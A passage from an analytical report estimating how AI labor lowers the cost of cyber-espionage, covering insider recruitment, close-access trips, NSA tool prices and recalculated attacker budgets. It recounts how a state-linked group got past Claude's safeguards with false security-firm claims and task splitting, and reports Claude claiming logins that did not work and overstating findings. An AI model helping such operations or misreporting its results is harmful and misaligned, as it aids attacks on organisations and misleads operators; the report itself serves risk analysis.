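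A worker hired this way gets the access of an ordinary remote employee, which may be enough for extortion. The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean workers had stolen source code and threatened to publish it. A spy who needs one laboratory's most protected research would have to get a particular job there and then earn more trust, which could take years.

### Insiders at AI companies

According to both RAND studies, AI companies should worry about insiders. The experts in the 2024 study had widely varying views on human intelligence techniques and disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and deserved significant effort.

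Participants in the 2026 study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to the techniques behind AI progress. The difference from the 2024 study is probably partly due to the attacker's target. The 2024 study was about the learned parameters of leading models, which can take up terabytes, so a bribed employee still has to get a huge amount of data past the company's monitoring. By contrast, an employee may be able to explain a valuable technique aloud in a few sentences. Neither study settles the matter, because only three of the 20 participants in the 2026 study had expertise in human intelligence attacks, and only two of the 32 experts interviewed for the 2024 study specialized in insider threats.

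Public cases at AI companies involve job offers more than bribes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and Google engineer who had uploaded the company's proprietary information and left for his own startup. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to prosecutors, a Chinese startup had also offered him about $14,800 a month to become its chief technology officer. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. Neither case shows an intelligence service recruiting an employee by message, with or without AI.

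A rival can disguise payment for secrets as a salary. It may want an engineer's skill, the files he steals or both, and the engineer can tell himself that he is only changing jobs. AI could help the rival identify suitable people and write to them, but the offer is convincing only if the rival can pay the salary.

Defenders can also raise the number of insiders an attacker needs. For protection against leading states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose encrypting research areas separately, so that a planted employee could reach only one. An attacker who needed three areas would then have to recruit three people. At the $570,000 per recruit assumed earlier, this would cost $1.7 million, or 17 percent of an OC4 operation's maximum budget. With cheap and more persuasive AI, recruiting all three would cost about $575,000.

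Other proposed measures make approaches easier to notice. Employees would have to report certain relationships, and the company would plant false information to trace leaks. If such rules raised the share of failed approaches that employees report from 30 to 60 percent, the cost of using persuasive AI to recruit one person would rise from $191,750 to $311,750. The company would also learn of an attempt sooner and could warn employees the attacker had not yet contacted.

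## Close-access operations

A close-access operation puts a person or device physically near or inside the target. Attackers who cannot recruit an employee may still be able to send someone who has no legitimate role there. An insider has such a role and can often help from home.

Close access also differs from tampering with equipment in transit. The Register (2013), reporting on leaked NSA tools, describes officers who intercept a laptop ordered online, add hardware and send it on in the correct packaging. They need control over the delivery, but nobody has to go near the target. Other tools in the leak did require close access, because someone had to break into private property to install the hardware.

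### When someone has to be there

Some networks, such as the one that controlled Iran's centrifuges, have no connection to the internet, so an attacker has to get something or someone across the gap. RAND notes that AI companies can't easily isolate their leading models, because customers expect to use them online at any time.

Other targets communicate by radio signals that fade with distance, though better equipment can extend the range. An NSA catalog from 2008 and 2009 lists a portable system called NIGHTSTAND that could attack Windows computers over a wireless connection from up to eight miles away.

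Some tools work only after someone handles the target's hardware, though more engineering may remove that requirement. The first version of DROPOUTJEEP, an NSA tool for spying on iPhones, required "close access methods", according to Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*. The agency planned a remote version.

Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, seems to have used travel as a fallback. A 2018 US indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, alleges that GRU teams went abroad when remote hacking had failed to capture a login, or when the captured account lacked access to the information they wanted. If the service followed that rule, improving its remote hacking enough to reach 80 percent of targets instead of 60, for example, would halve the number that required travel.

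### What the devices cost

In December 2013, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published 49 pages of the NSA catalog. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked it. The table lists some of the catalog's prices.

| Device | Unit price |
|---|---|
| Cable that reveals what a monitor is showing | $30 |
| Keystroke monitor for computers that are not online | $30 |
| Small computer for collecting Wi-Fi traffic | $6,000 |
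| Network socket with a hidden radio | $10,740 |
| USB connectors with a hidden radio | $4,000 to $24,960 |
| Portable mobile phone network | $250,000 |

The cheapest devices need expensive equipment to work. The $30 monitor cable works only when someone aims a radar at it, and the catalog lists a radar system at $40,000. Even so, the catalog's most expensive item would use only 2.5 percent of an OC4 operation's $10 million budget.

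The catalog also prices many software tools, including DROPOUTJEEP, at $0, although they took work to develop. The prices therefore seem to cover the cost of supplying one more copy to a unit of the same agency and leave out at least some of the development costs, which a newcomer would have had to pay.

Much of this hardware is now available for little or nothing. In 2014, security researchers started the NSA Playset, a project to recreate the catalog's tools with open-source designs and ordinary parts. The $180 USB cable that RAND mentions costs less than a twentieth of the price of the NSA's cheapest USB connector, though the two may not do the same things. Because the hardware was already cheap before AI could help design it, AI can't lower its price much further.

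### Four officers in The Hague

The GRU's 2018 attempt on the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows what else a close-access operation needs. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes the attempt day by day. Four officers flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on April 10 with diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy employee escorted them at the airport. They rented a Citroën and photographed the OPCW's surroundings. On April 13 they parked at the hotel next door, with an antenna under a jacket in the trunk. Dutch military intelligence stopped them that afternoon and expelled them the same day.

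According to the indictment, only two of the four officers were hackers, and the other two provided support. The team carried €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, or about $45,000 in total (DutchNews.nl, 2018). *The Evolution of Russian Physical-Cyber Espionage*, an article by the security company Trellix, suggests that the money was for expenses and emergencies. The total is therefore a rough ceiling on what the officers expected to spend in cash, and does not show what their pay or equipment cost.

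The next table estimates the cost of such a trip. It assumes two weeks' work per officer at $100,000 a year, and uses the price of the catalog's Wi-Fi computer as a stand-in for the equipment. It also assumes that replacing an officer whose face and name have become public costs a year's pay. Members of this team made at least four known trips, to Rio de Janeiro, Lausanne, Kuala Lumpur and The Hague, and were caught on the last one, so the table uses a 25 percent chance of capture per trip.

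| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Pay of two hackers | $7,700 |
| Pay of two support officers | $7,700 |
| Flights, hotels and car | $10,000 |
| Equipment | $6,000 |
| Expected loss from capture (25 percent of $400,000) | $100,000 |
| Total | $131,400 |

The expected loss from capture makes up about three-quarters of the total, and equipment less than 5 percent. The estimated 25 percent chance of capture is probably too high, because the team may have made other trips that nobody has discovered. But even if the chance were 5 percent, the expected loss would be $20,000 and still the largest item.

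The estimate omits much of what Russia lost. A laptop and other equipment linked the officers to earlier operations, and one officer had kept the receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks. Trellix thinks the team kept such receipts to claim expenses. The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland for April 17 and planned to attack a laboratory there that worked with the OPCW, but they never made the trip. The team's leader, Evgenii Serebriakov, could no longer travel unnoticed. Russia did keep the officers' skills, however, and according to Trellix, Serebriakov later took charge of another GRU hacking unit.

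The passports and the embassy's help don't appear in the table either, because a state already has them. They may have spared the officers a trial. A criminal in the same car park would have risked prison and wanted payment for that risk.

Close access can be very cheap when nobody catches the team. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that two of the same officers traveled to Lausanne on September 18, 2016, during an anti-doping conference. By about the next day, they had broken into a conference hotel's Wi-Fi, which they used to reach a Canadian official's laptop. Colleagues then used the official's login to enter his organization's network in Canada. A week's pay for both officers would have been about $3,800.

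### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

The Stuxnet operation depended on a person who could enter the Natanz enrichment plant, but published accounts disagree about who he was. *Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. By its account, the AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the plant by posing as a mechanic for a front company. In 2024, after a two-year investigation, Modderkolk's newspaper *de Volkskrant* identified the man as a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*.

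Van Sabben had a technical background, worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. An intelligence service could not have created all of that for one operation by hiring more analysts, so it had to find someone who already had it.

How the malware was delivered is also in dispute. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports a claim by one of the newspaper's sources that van Sabben installed a water pump carrying the malware. Ralph Langner, who analyzed Stuxnet in depth, objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Earlier reports described a USB drive. It is also unclear whether van Sabben knew what he was delivering. In the Netherlands, the story led to an argument about how much the intelligence services knew and what they had told ministers. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet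 Operation* argues that the services are unlikely to have acted on their own.

However these disputes are resolved, the operation depended on delivery, which may have been a small part of its budget. If the AIVD had paid its man a hypothetical $1 million, that would have been at most 0.1 percent of the $1 billion to $2 billion that a former CIA director reportedly gave as Stuxnet's development cost, a figure some experts doubt. If nobody could enter the plant, the rest of the money would have paid for malware that its makers could not deliver.

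He may not have been essential to the whole campaign, however. Stuxnet could spread by itself and reportedly infected hundreds of thousands of devices, so later versions may have reached the plant without his help. But spreading so widely also made researchers more likely to find it.

### Through the neighbor's network

APT28's attack on the organization in Washington is the best test of whether a remote operation can replace physical presence. The Dutch government ties APT28 to the same GRU unit as the men caught in The Hague. Almost four years later, in 2022, the group reached its target's Wi-Fi through computers in nearby buildings. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* quotes Volexity's judgment that the operator could stay "thousands of miles away".

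The estimate for The Hague puts the cost of a trip at roughly $131,400. A service that avoids the trip could instead pay for about 16 months of one person's remote work at $100,000 a year. If AI reduces the cost of skilled work to 14.5 percent of its current level, as in the running example, the same money buys about nine years. A patient attacker should therefore prefer the remote route wherever it exists.

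APT28 could reach the target's Wi-Fi in Washington through a neighbor because the Wi-Fi required only a password, which APT28 already had, and the weakly defended neighbor had a suitable computer within range. Cheap labor helps with some of these conditions by letting an attacker try more neighbors. If each neighbor has a 30 percent chance of offering a suitable computer, an attacker has a 66 percent chance of finding one after trying three neighbors and a 97 percent chance after trying ten. But trying more neighbors doesn't help if the Wi-Fi requires a second login step or the target stands alone on a large site.

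Trellix doubts that the method has much of a future. It says there is no evidence that any Russian group has used it since, probably because it takes extra planning, is hard to repeat and leaves traces in wireless logs. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of disuse, because the intruders in Washington deleted their files and relied heavily on software already on the machines, and similar attacks could easily go unnoticed. Trellix also counts local helpers and equipment on the ground among the method's costs, but the Washington attack, as Volexity describes it, involved neither.

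The point about planning may also become outdated, since AI could make planning cheaper. The traces are a more lasting problem, because each additional neighbor is another organization that might notice the intrusion and whose logs could help investigators follow the attacker's path. Defenders can also remove the opportunity by giving their Wi-Fi the same login protection as their other services.

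### Hired teenagers

Russia may also have found a cheaper way to get someone physically close to a target. In 2025, Dutch police arrested two 17-year-olds whom pro-Russian hackers had reportedly recruited on Telegram. Uren (2025), in *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy*, writes that the authorities accuse them of collecting Wi-Fi data along a route in The Hague that passed Europol, the EU's judicial agency Eurojust and the Canadian embassy.

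Russian services have hired people across Europe for sabotage, surveillance and graffiti since at least 2022, but Uren considers using such recruits for cyber espionage new. He doubts that teenagers can replace trained hackers, but they can map the wireless networks around a building, which would help skilled colleagues elsewhere plan an attack through a neighbor's network.

This arrangement shifts the risk to the recruits. The GRU officers flew home in 2018, while the teenagers faced the Dutch courts. Their arrest does little harm to the people who hired them, who can recruit someone else. German authorities have warned the public that such "disposable agents" face prosecution, which may lead recruits to demand more money or deter some altogether. Many recruits probably don't appreciate the danger, so they don't ask to be paid for it.

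The service gives up some control in return. An amateur may collect the wrong data, keep incriminating messages or talk to the police. Uren thinks Western agencies would find outsourcing such work unthinkable, so the savings are not equally available to every state.

### What AI would change on a trip

In The Hague, one of the officers' laptops had been used to look up the OPCW and its location. AI could do that research, identify neighboring organizations and suggest where to place an antenna. It could also sort what the GRU's teams collected and replace some of the remote support they received from Russia.

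These savings are small if the same people still travel. If AI took over 90 percent of the two hackers' work at 5 percent of what that work costs now, it would save about $6,600, or 5 percent of the trip's estimated cost.

AI would save much more if it allowed fewer people to go. If the two support officers could run the equipment with an AI system's guidance, the two hackers could stay at home. Sending two officers instead of four would halve pay, travel and the expected loss from capture, reducing the total from $131,400 to $68,700. About 80 percent of that saving comes from the lower expected loss from capture.

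The same guidance could make untrained recruits more useful by telling them where to walk and checking whether their data are complete. Uren and Trellix do not mention AI in their accounts of the Dutch teenagers, so the case does not demonstrate this.

AI planning might also prevent careless mistakes. A system that checked the team's belongings could have prompted an officer to throw away his taxi receipt. Throwing it away might not have saved the operation, because Dutch intelligence noticed the men during routine counterintelligence work the day after they landed. A partner service also supplied information about their plans. In addition, two of their passport numbers differed by a single digit, which they could not have fixed themselves.

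The person on site needs more training for some targets than for others. A teenager can carry a receiver past an embassy on a public street, but getting into Natanz required someone the plant's guards had a reason to admit.

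## Three attacker budgets recalculated with AI labor

To estimate how much an operation could save, an analyst has to assume how much of the work AI can do. Some evidence on this now comes from a real espionage campaign and from tests on simulated networks. The tests are less informative about non-labor inputs, because the researchers supplied a starting position, machines to work from and a model that would not refuse.

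### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to spy on roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The company confirmed a few successful intrusions.

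Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen logins and sorted stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets, the stolen logins to use and the data to take, and they decided when to move from scouting to exploitation. They also built the software that coordinated the attacks, so Claude's share of the total work was probably somewhat lower.

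The group needed few expensive tools. It relied mostly on open-source programs for testing security, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote software to connect them to Claude. In the example above, Claude gained the foothold itself, so the group did not need to buy one from a broker. Anthropic mentions no bribed employees or visits to the targets, but it could see only what the group did with Claude, so it would have missed purchases made elsewhere.

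The group's operators got Claude's help by falsely claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and splitting the attacks into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic then banned the accounts it found during a ten-day investigation, so the group lost an input it had used for most of its work, much as a criminal loses a server when the hosting company shuts it down.

Claude also claimed to have logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to take time to check its results.

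### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten.

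Every attempt began with access to the network, which had no active defenders. Setting off an alarm had no consequences, and AISI had built in a route to the goal.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no planted attack route. OpenAI's two Astra models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

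The models had no logins at the start, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal services directly. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored logins.

| Input or condition | GTG-1002 | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
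|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Claude found and exploited flaws | Supplied | Network access supplied, without logins |
| Machines to attack from | Supplied by the operators | Supplied | Supplied |
| Exploits | Written by Claude | Written by the model for planted flaws | Developed by the model |
| Insiders and close access | None reported | None | None |
| Defenders | Whatever the real targets had | None | Automated protection, but no security team |
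| Access to the model | Obtained by deception | Supplied | Supplied, with safeguards disabled |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evading detection, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested earlier models, found that they missed hidden ways into a network and left warning signs when defenses were active.

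In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that fending them off took real effort.

### SaferAI's estimates for 2025 models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by researchers at SaferAI and other organizations, estimates AI's effect on nine types of attack. Its figures for current AI refer to the models of 2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one type of attack, discussed their disagreements and then revised their answers. To cover the other types, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked those results for implausible values.

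The estimates suggested that AI increased the expected harm from seven of the nine types of attack by increasing the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack. AI helped most with initial access, running malicious code and causing damage at the end of an attack. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more.

The simulated experts closely matched the human experts on probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, the simulated experts often predicted smaller increases, and the human experts disagreed most among themselves. The study is therefore better evidence that AI helps at many stages than of how much it helps. It also measures harm, so its results cannot be used directly as estimates of cost savings.

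### Three budgets before AI

The next table gives one illustrative budget for each of RAND's three highest levels, using the prices and examples from earlier sections. Each cell shows the figure used in the calculation, followed by a range. The high figures can't all apply at once, because their sum would exceed RAND's budget ceilings.

| Input | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labor | $500,000 ($120,000–$1 million) | $5 million ($1.2–10 million) | $300 million ($72–600 million) |
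| Initial access | $8,000 ($439–$100,000) | Made by own staff | $153 million ($7.6–765 million) |
| Infrastructure | $13,000 ($200–$13,000) | $100,000 ($27,000–$100,000) | $40 million ($2–202 million) |
| Exploits | $100,000 ($0–$100,000) | $1.5 million ($100,000–$7 million) | $30 million ($7.5–75 million) |
| Insiders | $50,000 ($0–$1 million) | $640,000 ($320,000–$960,000) | $16 million ($3.2–32 million) |
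| Close access | None | $230,000 ($116,000–$464,000) | $6 million ($1.2–11.6 million) |
| Total | $671,000 | $7.47 million | $545 million |
| Labor share | 75% | 67% | 55% |

The figures rest on these assumptions:

- **Direct labor:** RAND's headcounts work for six months at OC3, one year at OC4 and three years at OC5. Pay is $100,000 a year, with a range from a Conti developer's $24,000 to $200,000. The OC4 staff spend half their time on the operation, because full-time pay would use up the whole $10 million.
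- **Initial access:** The OC3 group buys an administrator's account from a broker. The OC5 operation bears a fifth of three years' spending on a program like *SIGINT Enabling*, since a leading state runs only a handful of such operations. The range is from 1 percent of that spending to all of it.
- **Infrastructure:** The OC3 group rents every service on Deloitte's list at the top price. The OC4 operation spends about as much as the Russian officers did in bitcoin. The OC5 operation bears a fifth of what GENIE would spend on equipment, supplies, rent and travel in three years.
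- **Exploits:** The OC3 group buys one zero-day for corporate network equipment. The OC4 operation buys one Chrome chain at Crowdfense's price, and the OC5 operation buys 20.
- **Insiders:** The OC3 group bribes one person at whichever company it can. The OC4 operation recruits two people and the OC5 operation 50, at $320,000 each. That is the cost in the earlier recruitment example without the recruiters' labor.
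- **Close access:** The OC4 operation makes two trips like the one to The Hague, and the OC5 operation makes 50, at $116,000 each without the officers' pay.

The recruiters and traveling officers are on the attacker's staff, so their pay is already counted under direct labor. The budgets omit special test sites, such as the centrifuge installation rebuilt for Stuxnet, and most of what a state spent on its hacking capability before the operation began.

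### The same budgets with AI labor

Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the direct labor at 5 percent of its former cost. At OC3, people then do $50,000 of the original $500,000 of work, and AI does the other $450,000 for $22,500. Adding $171,000 for the other inputs gives a total of $243,500.

| | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining human labor | $50,000 | $500,000 | $30 million |
| Computation and model access | $22,500 | $225,000 | $13.5 million |
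| Other inputs | $171,000 | $2.47 million | $245 million |
| New total | $243,500 | $3.2 million | $288.5 million |
| Reduction in cost | 2.8 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| New total if purchases also get cheaper | $216,500 | $2.86 million | $210 million |
| Reduction in cost | 3.1 times | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |

The last two rows include the labor embodied in the purchased inputs, assumed to be half the price of access, a fifth of the price of infrastructure and a quarter of the price of exploits. The fraction for infrastructure is close to MaxiDed's labor share, and the one for exploits is the middle of the range that DeSombre Bernsen's figures imply. The fraction for access is a guess. The embodied labor comes to $31,600 at OC3, $395,000 at OC4 and $92 million at OC5. The calculation also assumes sellers pass on all their savings, which favors the attacker.

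Embodied labor makes the most difference at OC5 because the access program is so large. If the program's payments to technology companies mostly bought cooperation rather than engineering, the reduction would stay closer to 1.9-fold. A state that already had the access and could use it at no extra cost would pay $392 million before AI and $135.5 million afterward, a 2.9-fold reduction.

At OC4, an attacker could save more by making its own exploits than by waiting for brokers to cut their prices. XBOW's Chrome chain cost at most $58,500 in AI charges and pay, not counting the months of preparation. If the attacker built a chain at that price instead of making the $1.5 million purchase, the OC4 total would fall to about $1.75 million. The total before AI was 4.3 times as high.

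### Computation and model access

The assumed price of AI labor may be too low. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt at The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models were much cheaper than the human work, but none completed more than half of the 32 steps on average.

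An attacker also pays for failed attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure proposed by Irregular, cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. At $85 per attempt and the newer Mythos Preview's success rate of six in ten, each success would cost about $142. Twenty hours of human work at $100,000 a year cost about $1,000, so the AI would cost 14 percent as much as the person, not 5 percent. This is only a rough check because it combines an older model's price with a newer model's success rate. At 14 percent, the OC3 budget would fall by a factor of 2.4 instead of 2.8.

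Harder tasks can be much more expensive. AISI found that each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. If each doubling added five percentage points, raising the success rate from 30 to 60 percent would take six doublings, increasing the cost of an $85 attempt 64-fold to $5,440. A well-funded attacker could afford that for one important target, but a criminal attacking thousands of companies could not.

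Getting access to a suitable model may be harder than paying for the computation. AISI disabled the safeguards on the models that solved Zero Energy, which an ordinary customer can't do. GTG-1002 got around Claude's safeguards for a while, but a long operation might lose its accounts halfway through, and the model's provider could pass evidence to the authorities. AI saves the group $427,500 in the OC3 budget, so it could pay up to that much for reliable access to an unrestricted model and still break even. At OC4 the limit is about $4.3 million. A state that could compel a domestic AI company to cooperate would already have this access as an endowment.

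Open-weight models avoid the problem, because their developers cannot withdraw them or see how people use them. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best ones were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Help Net Security quotes an NCSC official who expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

For now, choosing an open model can mean giving up important capabilities. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It also failed to produce a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models succeeded with 20. An attacker limited to Kimi K3 would probably still have to buy such exploits or pay people to write them.

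### The two assumptions that matter most

Even if AI cost 20 percent as much as people, the OC3 budget would fall by a factor of 2.2. The savings depend more on how much work AI takes over and how much the other inputs cost. In the next table, AI takes over either 90 or 60 percent of direct labor. Sixty percent would be realistic if a third of the staff were recruiters, field officers and officials whom AI could not replace, and AI did 90 percent of everyone else's work. Such a staff is more likely at OC4 and OC5 than in a criminal group of ten hackers.

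| Labor taken over by AI | Cost of other inputs | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Half | 3.7 times | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | As listed | 2.8 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 90% | Double | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 60% | Half | 1.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | As listed | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 60% | Double | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

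None of these combinations makes an operation four times cheaper. The savings vary less between levels than between assumptions, so the table is weak evidence that OC3 groups would save the largest share of their costs. When AI takes over only 60 percent of the labor, cheaper purchases help less, because the remaining staff become the largest expense in most of these cases.

An attacker who used AI to make its own exploits, as in the OC4 example, could save more than the table shows.

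### What an OC3 group would still lack

An OC3 group can spend at most $1 million, so it could not afford the recalculated OC4 operation at $3.2 million. Making its own exploits would reduce the cost to about $1.75 million. If the target also required no insiders and no trips, the cost would fall to about $884,000:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Remaining human labor | $500,000 |
| Computation and model access | $225,000 |
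| Infrastructure | $100,000 |
| Exploits made with AI | $58,500 |
| Total | $883,500 |

A lack of money might therefore no longer keep an OC3 group from mounting an OC4 operation against a target it can reach entirely over the internet. Murphy and Stone note that hackers, unlike makers of biological or radiological weapons, need neither a laboratory nor controlled materials. They say a laptop and easily scalable resources, such as proxies and virtual machines, are enough, which is accurate for attacks on poorly defended companies.

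Even with unlimited AI labor, however, the group could not make unlimited attempts against a target with a good security team. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of alerting the defenders, the group would have only an 11 percent chance of making ten attempts unnoticed. The group would also need skill at avoiding detection, where the tests show much less progress.

The group could not reach many OC4 targets this way. Getting into an isolated network would require an insider or a visit to the site. The group could afford a large bribe but might find nobody willing to take it, and its own people would travel without diplomatic passports. The group would also lack a state's legal power to intercept communications. In Zhang's scheme, AI would raise the group's rating for technical skill but not its rating for infrastructure.

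At OC5, the non-labor inputs alone cost $245 million, 245 times the OC3 group's maximum budget. More than half of that pays for access through technology companies. Even with the money, an OC3 group could not build such access within an operation that lasts only months.
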